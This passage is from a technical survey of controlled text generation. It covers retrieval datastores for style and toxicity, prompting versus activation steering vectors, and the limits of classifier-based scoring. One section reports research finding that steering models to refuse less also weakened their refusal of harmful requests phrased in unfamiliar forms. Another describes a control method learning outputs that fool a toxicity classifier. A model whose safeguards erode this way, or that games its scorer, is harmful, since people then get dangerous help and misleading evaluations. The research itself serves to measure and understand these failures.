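Khandelwal and colleagues retrieved 1,024 neighbours at each step from a datastore with 103 million entries, one for each token in a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered a model's perplexity on other Wikipedia articles from 18.65 to 16.12. Switching to a datastore of books had a larger effect, lowering a Wikipedia-trained model's perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47, though a model trained on books reached 11.89. The best weight for the retrieved neighbours, λ, was 0.25 on Wikipedia and 0.65 on books.

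If a datastore of novels can make a model trained on Wikipedia better at predicting novels, a datastore of polite requests might make it more polite. But the search retrieves contexts that resemble the current text and does not select for the wanted style.

### Adding a style value to the search

Trotta and colleagues addressed this problem for politeness, formality and toxicity. Their model takes a style value as an extra input, converts it into 96 numbers and joins these to the 1,024 that represent the text. The stored vectors then reflect style as well as content, so a search with the value for "polite" should find contexts that are relevant and polite.

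They also compared two ways of filling the datastore. A mixed datastore holds text of every style, so selection by style depends entirely on the style value. A separate datastore holds only one style, such as the most polite 37% of requests in the Stanford corpus. This polite datastore has only about 4,100 requests, while the formal and informal datastores have about 107,000 sentences each.

Before building any datastore, they measured how well the language model alone predicted each corpus. They first trained it on Wikipedia and then finetuned it on the style corpus:

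| Corpus | Wikipedia training only: no style input | Wikipedia training only: style input | After finetuning: no style input | After finetuning: style input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 218 | 164 | 126 | 78 |
| Formality | 161 | 148 | 77 | 60 |
| Toxicity | 212 | 186 | 125 | 93 |

After finetuning, style input lowered perplexity by 38% for politeness, 22% for formality and 26% for toxicity. Some of this gain is unrelated to style. Wikipedia has no style labels, so Trotta and colleagues used random style values in the first stage of training. These values carried no information about style, but the model's perplexity was already 25%, 8% and 12% lower than that of the model without them. The researchers think the slightly larger network is a likely reason. The gap widened during finetuning, which is better evidence that the model learned to use the values.

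### What a small human test can support

Eleven students then compared pairs of continuations. For each pair they chose the more fluent text and the one closer to a given style:

| Comparison | Preferred for fluency | Preferred for style |
|---|---|---|
| Separate datastore over mixed | 54.2% | 51.8% |
| Retrieval over no retrieval | 52.3% | 49.3% |
| Style input over no style input | 51.2% | 52.7% |

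Each student answered a random fifth of 440 questions, which makes about 968 answers in total. If the questions were spread evenly over the tested settings, about 440 answers concerned style input. The 95% margin of error for a proportion near one half is then:

1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5 / 440) ≈ 0.047

The true preference for the model with style input could therefore be anywhere from about 48% to 57%, which includes no preference. The other two comparisons had about 264 answers each and a margin of 6 points, so none of the six results clearly differs from 50%. The real margins are wider because two to four students judged the same pair, so their answers are not independent. A lead of 2.7 points would need about 1,300 independent answers to pass the usual test of significance.

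Trotta and colleagues also report differences between styles. For instance, separate datastores improved style more for politeness than for the other attributes, and the model without style input was more fluent after toxic and impolite prompts. Each result rests on only a fraction of the answers, so they are at best ideas to check in a larger test.

Judging by the texts, the students seem to have had a hard choice. In one example the researchers chose as a success, the prompt ends "Did you read my comments?" and the target style is polite. The model continues, "Vote under the changed circumstances? Would you please have a look?" The second sentence is polite, but the first makes no sense. The researchers gave the neighbours a weight of 0.8, well above the best values in the original work, and suggest that a lower weight might have produced more fluent text.

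### Why lower perplexity did not produce better text

*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found a similar mismatch without any style control. Retrieval lowered the perplexity of a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text from 14.8 to 12.6. But when three English teachers and editors compared the model's continuations with and without retrieval, they preferred those without it 51% of the time. They found 37% of the choices difficult, and all three agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs.

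This is partly because perplexity is an average, so a few large improvements can dominate it. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct next token in only 42% of cases and lowered it in the rest. Suppose the base model gives each of ten correct tokens a probability of 0.2, for a perplexity of 5. If retrieval raises four of them to 0.5 and lowers six to 0.15, perplexity falls to about 4.1 even though most predictions got worse. The large gains tend to come from names, facts and near-copies of stored sentences. But a model generating text has to choose every word, and many slightly worse choices can cancel out a few much better ones.

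Retrieval also becomes less reliable as the model writes. Perplexity tests use contexts written by people, but during generation the model searches with its own text, which may be unlike anything in the datastore. An odd word can lead to a poor search, which makes another odd word more likely. As the generated text grew longer, the neighbours' predictions became uncertain faster than the base model's. The study suggests using the neighbours only when their predictions are confident.

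These findings may explain why retrieval did so little in the students' comparison. They do not explain the weak result for style input, because the perplexities in the table above came from the language model without retrieval. A simpler reason is that the two tests measure different abilities. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a polite request a person has already written, and a model can improve at this without learning to write a coherent one itself.

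### Goodtriever: toxic and non-toxic datastores

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *GOODTRIEVER*, use two datastores, one of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments. At each step the system searches both and combines the results with the base model:

p(v) ∝ p_base(v) · (p⁺(v) / p⁻(v))^α

Here p⁺ comes from the non-toxic neighbours, p⁻ from the toxic ones, and α is the control strength. This is the DExperts formula with datastores in place of the two finetuned models. Unlike the weighted sum, it can bring a word's probability close to zero. If a word has a probability of 0.02 among the non-toxic neighbours and 0.10 among the toxic ones, the ratio is 0.2. At the paper's setting of α = 2, the word's base probability is then multiplied by 0.2² = 0.04 before rescaling.

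As with SWAI's counts, a word that is missing from one side needs a small substitute value. The method also needs many neighbours. Perplexity was around 2,000 with 1,024 toxic neighbours and one non-toxic neighbour, but about 30 with 1,024 of each. Pozzobon and colleagues also set T to 100, which flattens the neighbours' probabilities and allows a higher α without ruining the text.

The datastores came from Civil Comments, split by the same rule as the training data for DExperts, with 264,000 toxic comments and 1.16 million non-toxic ones. The researchers tested GPT-2 Large on the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts that Liu and colleagues had used for DExperts:

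| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| GeDi | 0.24 | 0.06 | 48.1 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.2 |
| Goodtriever, toxic datastore only | 0.23 | 0.04 | 38.5 |
| Goodtriever, both datastores | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27.1 |

Goodtriever came close to DExperts on all three measures. Figures from the Goodtriever paper are not comparable with those from Liu and colleagues' paper, because Perspective API's scores had become lower over time and the Goodtriever researchers rescored the older methods' texts with the current version. On the same prompts, GPT-2 Large without control scored 0.39 in the Goodtriever paper but 0.527 in Liu and colleagues' paper.

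Goodtriever needed 77% more time than the base model for each continuation, and DExperts needed 212% more. Goodtriever was therefore 43% faster than DExperts, but the DExperts version in this comparison used an expert and an anti-expert as large as the base model. Liu and colleagues also tested small experts, which were 42% faster than the large ones, so Goodtriever's advantage might mostly disappear against them.

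The method also reduced toxicity in other model families, though by less in some. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and from 0.45 to 0.34 for a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family.

### How much text the datastores need

Goodtriever can reduce toxicity with far less text. In a test where the toxic datastore ranged from 10,000 to 10 million tokens and the non-toxic one from 500,000 to 40 million, expected maximum toxicity never exceeded 0.26, although the test used only 100 prompts.

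Other qualities depended more on datastore size. At 10 million toxic tokens, perplexity was 98 with the smallest non-toxic datastore and 29 with the largest. The lowest perplexity, 15, came with the smallest toxic datastore, but those texts were also the most repetitive. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so that low score doesn't indicate good writing.

Labels from Perspective API seemed to work better than human labels. With datastores of about 600,000 toxic and 900,000 non-toxic tokens, expected maximum toxicity was 0.18 with Perspective API labels and 0.22 with human labels. But Perspective API also scored the results, which favours datastores built from its own labels.

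### Adding new kinds of toxicity

A developer who discovers a new kind of abuse can add examples to the toxic datastore without training. Pozzobon and colleagues tested this with toxic comments about five subjects: politics, Muslims, race, LGBTQ people and Christians. They added the comments one subject at a time, with 1,284 to 2,389 comments for each, and used other toxic comments on the same subjects as prompts.

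| Method, after all five additions | Expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large without control | 0.63 |
| DExperts, finetuned further on each new set | 0.46 |
| Goodtriever, new set added to the datastore | 0.40 |
| DExperts, retrained on all sets so far | 0.37 |

DExperts did worst when each round of finetuning used only the newest comments, because it tended to forget the earlier ones, whereas a datastore keeps its old entries. Retraining on all the comments still gave the lowest toxicity, so Goodtriever's advantage is convenience. The full datastores from the main experiment also did better, at 0.33, which suggests that a couple of thousand comments per subject are too few to match a large collection.

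The paper does not test whether the method also suppresses harmless mentions of these groups, a known risk with labels from Civil Comments. To avoid this, the non-toxic datastore would need enough harmless mentions to balance the mentions in the toxic one.

### Nine languages

*From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison with DExperts to nine languages, using mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. It reported each result as a percentage reduction from mGPT's toxicity without control, because Perspective API's scores are not comparable between languages.

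Comments written in the language itself were available for English, Italian, French, Portuguese, Spanish and Russian. Using these, Goodtriever reduced expected maximum toxicity by 38% and DExperts by 28%. With machine translations of 3,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic English comments instead, the reductions were 44% and 32%. This is surprising, because translation usually lowered the comments' toxicity scores. The researchers favor the explanation that much of Perspective API's training data was translated from English, so translated comments may suit the scorer better than they suit native readers.

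They then added Arabic, Hindi and Korean, which have less training data. With the same translated comments in every language, Goodtriever reduced toxicity by 31% in these three languages and DExperts by only 12%. With different comments in each language, DExperts' reduction rose to 43%, while Goodtriever did better when the comments were the same. Finetuning can carry what a model learns from a Hindi comment over to Korean because comments in both languages change the same parameters. A datastore has no such mechanism, since an entry only helps when the search finds it. The better method for a language with little data therefore depends partly on whether developers translate the same comments into every language or different ones.

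### GRACE: filtering the neighbours by attribute

Goodtriever needs labelled text for its datastores. Wen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, start from unlabelled text and let a classifier label every entry, then filter the neighbours during the search. Each step works like this:

1. The system finds the 1,000 stored contexts closest in meaning to the text so far.
2. It keeps those that the classifier strongly associates with the wanted attribute, and separately those associated with its opposite.
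3. It computes the average next-word probabilities for each group and subtracts the second from the first.
4. It mixes the difference with the base model's probabilities and picks a word.
5. If the classifier finds that the text still lacks the attribute, the system adjusts the search towards the attribute and tries once more.

For example, GRACE might continue "The event seems" positively by first selecting "uneventful", discarding it and then selecting "perfect". The weight on the neighbours starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.4, because the opening words usually set the tone for the rest.

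The subtraction in step 3 cancels out what the two groups have in common, as the comparisons in GeDi and DExperts do. Human raters scored, from 1 to 5, how much the output resembled the source collections. The score was 1.57 with the subtraction and 4.03 without it, so retrieval brings in a lot of unwanted subject matter unless something removes it.

Wen and colleagues tested GRACE on sentiment and topic, but not on politeness, formality or toxicity. The longer the strong weighting lasted, the more accurate and less fluent the text became. For sentiment, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 98.9% while perplexity rose from 17.4 to 55.7. GeDi reached the same 98.9% at a perplexity of 88.4. Each method produced only 90 texts, so the gap between GRACE's 78.9% and FUDGE's 75.6% at a similar perplexity is three texts. GRACE took 10 seconds to generate 80 words, compared with 4 for GeDi and 6 for FUDGE.

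### Toxic prompts can retrieve toxic text

Systems that retrieve text for other purposes can change its tone by accident. RETRO is a 2022 design in which a language model learns during pretraining to use retrieved passages, mainly to improve its predictions and its factual accuracy. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, rebuilt it and compared a 1.5-billion-parameter version with an ordinary model of the same size on RealToxicityPrompts:

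| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, all prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Retrieval from the pretraining text | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Retrieval from Wikipedia | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

The search finds passages similar to the prompt, so a toxic prompt tends to retrieve toxic passages. Passages from the pretraining text had an average toxicity of 0.177, compared with 0.146 for the model's own output and 0.132 for passages from Wikipedia. The effect on the output is small, with toxicity probability rising by about 2 or 3 percentage points for both toxic prompts and others. The evidence that the effect is larger for toxic prompts is therefore weak.

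Filtering ten retrieved passages down to the two least toxic gave almost the same results as using the two closest. Wang and colleagues suspect that the less toxic passages were also less relevant, so the model made little use of them. GRACE filters a pool of 1,000 neighbours, which gives it a better chance of finding one that is both relevant and in the right style.

### Style examples in the prompt

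The methods above need access to a model's internal vectors or next-token probabilities. With an instruction-tuned model, one can instead put an example of the wanted style in the prompt. This was less practical with earlier models. When Wang and colleagues put a retrieved passage before an ordinary GPT model's input, its accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell well below its normal level, to around 24.5%, probably because irrelevant text influenced its output too much.

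Recent work on examples in prompts has concentrated on how to use an example once the system has one. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* prompts a model with an analysis of the example's register, meaning the features of its language that suit a particular situation, then asks for a rewrite in that style. This changed the style more strongly and preserved the meaning better than existing prompting methods. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) converts a vector that represents a text's style into a written instruction. To test the instruction, the researchers give it to an 8-billion-parameter model, measure how closely the new text matches the original's style, and compare the result with four prompting methods that imitate a sample text directly. A developer can read and correct a written description, whereas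 a sample also contains a topic that the model might copy.

Neither approach solves the problem of finding a suitable example, and RETRO's results show why an ordinary similarity search is risky. If a customer writes an angry message, the most similar stored messages may be angry too. A developer who wants courteous replies would do better to search only courteous replies for one that answers a similar complaint, much as Trotta and colleagues did with their separate datastores.

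## Instructions in the prompt and directions added to activations

Two methods steer a trained model without retraining it or adding a second model or a datastore. A developer can put an instruction such as "Answer formally" in the prompt, or add a fixed vector to the model's activations as it generates text. An instruction works on any chat model, including one that runs on another company's servers. Adding a vector requires access to the activations, which usually means having the model's weights.

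### How a model learns to "answer formally"

A base model tends to continue an instruction instead of following it, which put prompting at a disadvantage in the SWAI tests. Developers mainly use two kinds of training to change this, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025). In supervised finetuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. This is conditional training with an instruction in place of the label. In preference training, people or models compare responses, and the training makes the preferred ones more probable.

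An instruction serves much the same purpose as a control token, but its words already have meanings that the model learned in pretraining, whereas a new control token has to be learned through further training. A developer can therefore ask for a style that isn't labelled in any corpus, such as "formal, but friendly enough for a neighbour". However, these words don't correspond to a measured amount of formality.

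Instructions can also be more or less specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tests control at three levels: a broad aim, a strategy, and exact features of the wording. It warns that success at a broad level doesn't guarantee success at a finer one. For formality, the three levels might be "be formal", "write as if to a judge" and "use no contractions". A program can check the last of these, but it is also the easiest to satisfy without being formal, as in the reply "thursday. learn to read a schedule".

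### Requests for an exact degree of formality

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tests how precisely models meet such requests, using definitions from control theory, the engineering study of how inputs change a system's behavior. In its setup, a conversation starts from an opening, the user sends inputs, and a scorer gives each reply a number. A score is reachable from an opening if some sequence of inputs leads to it. A model is controllable over a range of scores if every score in the range is reachable from every opening.

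Controllability is different from calibration, which means that the reply has the score the user asked for. These invented models show the difference:

| Requested formality | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Model A is controllable and calibrated. Model B can reach all three scores, but users get the score they want only if they know to ask for the opposite. Model C writes fairly formal text whatever the request.

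A real test can't try every input, so the researchers sample them. They divide the scores into N bands and ignore any band that a random input reaches with a probability below p. The chance that m samples all miss a band with probability p is (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing at least one of N such bands is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the test needs:

m ≥ log(δ / N) / log(1 − p)

It also needs at least N samples, which is 104 conversations for each opening with 10 bands and both p and δ at 0.05. In the experiments, a score counted as reached if a reply came within 0.1 of it, and as controllable if it could be reached from at least 90% of openings.

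For formality, Cheng and colleagues asked three instruction-tuned models to write stories with a target formality chosen at random between 0 and 1. A separate model scored each story. If the score missed the target, the model that wrote the story received an automatic message with the actual score, the target, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Each conversation had up to five turns.

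When given only the request, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all tended to produce formal text. When the first request also included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09.

The corrections often made the models overshoot. A model that had written a story at 0.7 when asked for 0.4 might next write one at 0.1, even though the correction message included both the 0.7 and the 0.4. This was most visible in Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B when they had examples. The models seem to have followed the direction of the corrections better than their size.

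Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompted without examples, controllability rose with size, but calibration improved little beyond 4 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model still had an average error of about 0.25, which Cheng and colleagues compare with 0.33 for stories of random formality. But a model that always wrote at a formality of 0.5, whatever number was requested, would also have an average error of 0.25.

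Part of the difficulty may be the scale. "Formality 0.3" is a point on one scorer's scale, and the request alone doesn't show what kind of text gets that score, though examples can. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for a text of a certain length, so it can follow numbers whose meaning is clear. A developer who needs several degrees of formality will probably get better results by including a sample of each in the prompt than by using decimals. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and the strongest chat models may be more precise.

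*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) measures precision differently. A judge rates text written at intensity levels from 1 to 7, and the slope of the ratings against the levels shows how strongly the text responds. In one example, an invitation to a campus event gains an exclamation mark at a low level of enthusiasm and opens with "Get ready to celebrate" at the highest. The slope doesn't reflect constant errors, because text that is always two levels too enthusiastic has the same slope as text that is exactly right.

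A model can also meet the requested level but change something else. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) separates miscalibration, which is too much or too little of the requested change, from side effects, which are changes nobody requested. If a user asks for simpler wording and gets a text half as long, the shortening is a side effect. The study found side effects in every model family it tested, including strong models. Reinforcement learning reduced the overall error but did not eliminate them.

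### Adding a direction to the activations

A transformer processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a vector of activations, often with thousands of numbers. Many properties of text correspond roughly to a direction in this space. To build a steering vector for formality, a developer takes n formal texts and n informal ones, runs them through the model, and records the activation h at a chosen layer, often at the last token. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

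v = (1/n) Σ h(formal text) − (1/n) Σ h(informal text)

During generation, the system adds the vector to the activations at the same layer:

h′ = h + λv

The number λ is the control strength. Here is an invented example with two pairs of texts and only two activations per token:

| Pair | Informal | Formal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (5, 4) | (4, 1) |
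| Average | (1, 2) | (4, 3) | (3, 1) |

The steering vector is (3, 1). If the model's activation while writing a new text is (2, 2), then λ = 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 2.5) and λ = 1 moves it to (5, 3). Setting λ to −1 moves it to (−1, 1), which should make the text less formal. The later layers then process the changed activation as usual, with almost no extra computation. PPLM also changes a model's activations, but it calculates a new change for every token, while a steering vector stays the same.

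Like a model trained on labelled text, the vector also captures differences unrelated to style, such as topic, unless the texts come in pairs with the same content.

Both the layer where a direction is added and the strength of the addition need tuning. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried every layer and chose layer 13 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and layer 21 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Too high a strength can ruin the text, probably because the later layers then receive activations unlike any they received in training. Bing and Shao's inverted codes failed in a similar way.

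People notice the effect of a well-tuned vector. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 participants gave more than 7,000 ratings of text steered towards different emotions. With Llama 3, the effects were statistically significant across emotions and steering strengths.

### AxBench: instructions against vectors

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct comparison, *AxBench*, with 500 concepts and two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses. The researchers built the vectors from these texts at two layers of each model. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, which the researchers placed before the user's request.

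Each method then had to work the concept into answers to ten general requests. Five of these served to choose the best of 14 strengths and the other five to test it. A language model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (a), following the request (b) and fluency (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. The researchers also tested whether each method could detect a concept in existing text. They measured this as the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher rating than one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

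| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Finetuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned by training | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA is a form of finetuning that trains only a small number of added parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any one text.

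Instructions clearly outperformed vectors added to activations. The score for instructions rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the larger model, while the score for the difference-of-averages vector stayed at 0.24. Stronger vectors also made answers less relevant to the request.

The difference of averages was the best detector but steered the model poorly, and the classifier's weights steered it even worse. A direction can be a reliable sign of a concept without much affecting what the model writes. Similarly, capital letters are a good sign of formal writing, but adding them to a rude message doesn't make it formal.

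AxBench may underestimate how well vectors control style. Its concepts include subjects such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which are hard to fit into an unrelated answer, whereas almost any answer can be polite. The training texts may also have made the difference of averages less effective. One model wrote the texts with the concept and another wrote those without it, so the vector also includes the general difference between the two models' writing.

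Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoders can steer models much better than AxBench's results suggested. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept the best matches and tuned the strength of each one separately. The selected features came close to AxBench's LoRA score but still trailed prompting. They suggest that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. That training is also a good reason for a developer to choose prompting.

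Which method works better also depends on what a developer wants to change. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9 for personality traits with Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, vectors scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. According to the study, a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't easily supply knowledge about a person. Politeness and formality seem closer to personality traits, so vectors may work better for them than for AxBench's concepts.

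### When a vector works on some inputs and not others

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for 40 kinds of behaviour, mostly personality traits and opinions, using questions with two possible answers. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability, and it is positive when the vector works as intended.

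If the slope is 2 for six questions and −1 for the other four, the average is 0.8, so the vector appears to work even though it pushes the model the wrong way on 40% of the questions. In the study, slopes varied widely for every behaviour, and for several behaviours nearly half of the questions had a negative slope.

Some of the variation came from the test format. A vector could work better when the intended answer was "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No". The researchers had balanced these options in the training data, so balancing alone doesn't remove the problem. Much of the variation remained unexplained. A formality vector could similarly depend on features of the prompt unrelated to formality.

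Tan and colleagues also built vectors with one prompt and used them with another that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompt were usually easy to steer with the new one (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the vectors had a weaker effect on average. They tended to transfer better when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because developers most need a vector when the model doesn't already behave as they want.

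Mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models, so Tan and colleagues concluded that success depends more on the dataset than on the model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found large differences between them. They studied related techniques that compress several examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, into a vector. The aim is for the model to do the task without seeing the examples.

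The table shows how often a vector recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that the model had with five examples in its prompt:

| Type of vector | Share of model and task combinations |
|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 35% |

The best layer also varied widely, and for some models no layer worked. The techniques and tasks differ from those in Tan and colleagues' tests, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But good results on one or two models are weak evidence that a method will work on a third.

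### Predicting success from the training activations

A developer can estimate whether a vector is likely to work before generating any text. One indicator is agreement, which is how closely the difference within each pair matches the direction of the average difference. In the earlier example, the differences (2, 1) and (4, 1) both point in nearly the same direction as their average, (3, 1). The differences (6, −4) and (0, 6) have the same average, but neither points close to that direction.

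The other indicator is separation. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measure it with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance of the formal activations + variance of the informal activations)

Each variance here is a sum over all dimensions. With the informal activations unchanged, the two cases compare as follows:

| Pair differences | Steering vector | Agreement (average cosine) | SNR |
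|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (4, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.99 | 3.3 |
| (6, −4) and (0, 6) | (3, 1) | 0.47 | 0.2 |

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The steering vector is identical in both rows, so looking at it alone would not reveal the difference.

Braun found that both agreement and separation predict success for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Changing the form of the training prompts did not solve the problem. Seven types of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun attributes the problem to a single direction being too simple to represent some behaviours.

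Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the test to six newer models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Across these, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, accounting for about 58% of the variation. Agreement correlated with steerability nearly as strongly. In a simulation with a known feature direction, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the vector recovered that direction. This supports the idea that noisy training activations produce a vector that points the wrong way.

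A developer can compute these indicators using only activations already collected, so rejecting a bad set of training texts this way takes little extra work. However, the indicators have been tested mostly on two-choice questions, and they don't predict whether the steered text will be fluent.

Even a clear effect may not come from the intended attribute, because any large disturbance can change a model's output. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compares steering vectors with random directions, at strengths that change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. One vector, meant to stop a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from simply agreeing with users, moved the model's score by 4.2. The top 5% of completely random directions moved it by at least 2.3.

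A stricter comparison uses the same training pairs but randomly swaps which text counts as the positive example. To pass the full test, a vector had to beat all the random alternatives both on average and on the inputs where it worked worst. A vector for switching from English to French passed in both DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the Qwen model. A vector for reducing toxicity passed only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the same method can have a specific effect in one model without clear evidence of one in another. A small departure from the test's statistical assumptions could overturn even the passing results.

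### Safety under unfamiliar inputs

A vector can have its intended effect and leave the text fluent, but still change something else important. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering that makes models less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. They tested five steering methods on four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

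Most of the methods reduced unnecessary refusals, and ordinary checks found little damage. General knowledge, mathematics and fluency mostly held up, and the models still refused most plainly harmful requests. But when harmful requests came in a form unlike the training examples, the steered models were less safe than the originals. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where a higher score is safer:

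| Harmful requests | Before steering | After steering, by method |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 0.97 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| In an unfamiliar form | 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.36 |

The drop occurred even though the training data for these vectors included harmful requests paired with refusals, to preserve the model's tendency to refuse. Goyal and Daumé found a likely cause. The unfamiliar requests produced activations much like those for harmless requests, so a vector that made the model more likely to answer harmless requests had the same effect on these.

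The problem also appeared when Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely more on information in the prompt, even when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steering worked, and the models still answered well when the prompt contained no such information. But irrelevant information misled them more often than before.

Neither experiment steered politeness or formality, so the size of any similar effect from steering them is unknown. A politeness vector could plausibly make a model more compliant as well as more polite, because polite replies in the training texts often agree to a request. Developers can reduce this risk by including polite refusals among the examples, but they would still need to repeat their safety tests on the steered model, using inputs unlike those examples.

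## How success is scored, and what the scores miss

In most tests of control, researchers generate many texts, have an attribute classifier score each one and report an average. According to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, 2023), Perspective API is the most widely used toxicity classifier. Because nobody has to read the texts, a test with 250,000 continuations is feasible.

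The result depends on the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a share π of the outputs really has the attribute, and the classifier accepts a share s of those and a share f of the rest. Then:

measured accuracy = s · π + f · (1 − π)

If the classifier accepts 90% of successful outputs (s = 0.9) and 20% of failures (f = 0.2), a method that succeeds 50% of the time scores 55%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 76%. The gap shrinks, but the better method still scores higher. The order can change if the methods fail in different ways. If the classifier accepts 80% of the weaker method's failures, that method scores 85%, above the better method's 76%.

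### When the scorer and the control method share mistakes

A control method can learn to produce the very texts that fool the classifier, especially if the same classifier guided it. Take an invented classifier that recognizes crude insults but misses courteous contempt, and a method that uses it to make 100 outputs less toxic:

| | Crude insults | Courteous contempt | Harmless | Measured toxicity | Actual toxicity |
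|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before control | 14 | 6 | 80 | 14% | 20% |
| After control | 0 | 13 | 87 | 0% | 13% |

The method helped, but half of the insults only became more courteous, and the classifier counts those as successes.

Scoring with a second classifier solves this only if its mistakes differ from the first's. Detoxify and Perspective API are separate programs, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify was trained on data from three competitions run by Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective, and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. The same problem arises when a classifier trained on GYAFC scores a model that learned formality from GYAFC.

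Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels and then used Perspective to score the resulting models. They give DExperts as an example, but it fits only partly. Its expert and anti-expert were trained on human votes in Civil Comments, although Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also collected those votes. Another model, which Liu and colleagues compared with DExperts, fits better. It was trained on the 2% of OpenWebText documents that Perspective scored as least toxic, about 150,000 documents, and Perspective then scored its output.

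### Twelve systems under the same test

Published scores are open to doubt because of circularity, and also because each paper tends to use its own prompts and classifier. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) tested a range of systems under the same conditions to see whether the published results held up.

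Lorandi and Belz searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, in September 2023. Of 380 papers, 110 presented a new model or method for controlled generation, and 44 of those controlled sentiment, topic or the inclusion of keywords, the three most common attributes. Only 10 had public code and trained models. They dropped two of these because their topics did not match the others', then added two widely used systems from outside the archive and two instruction-tuned models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. The final 12 include CTRL, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts.

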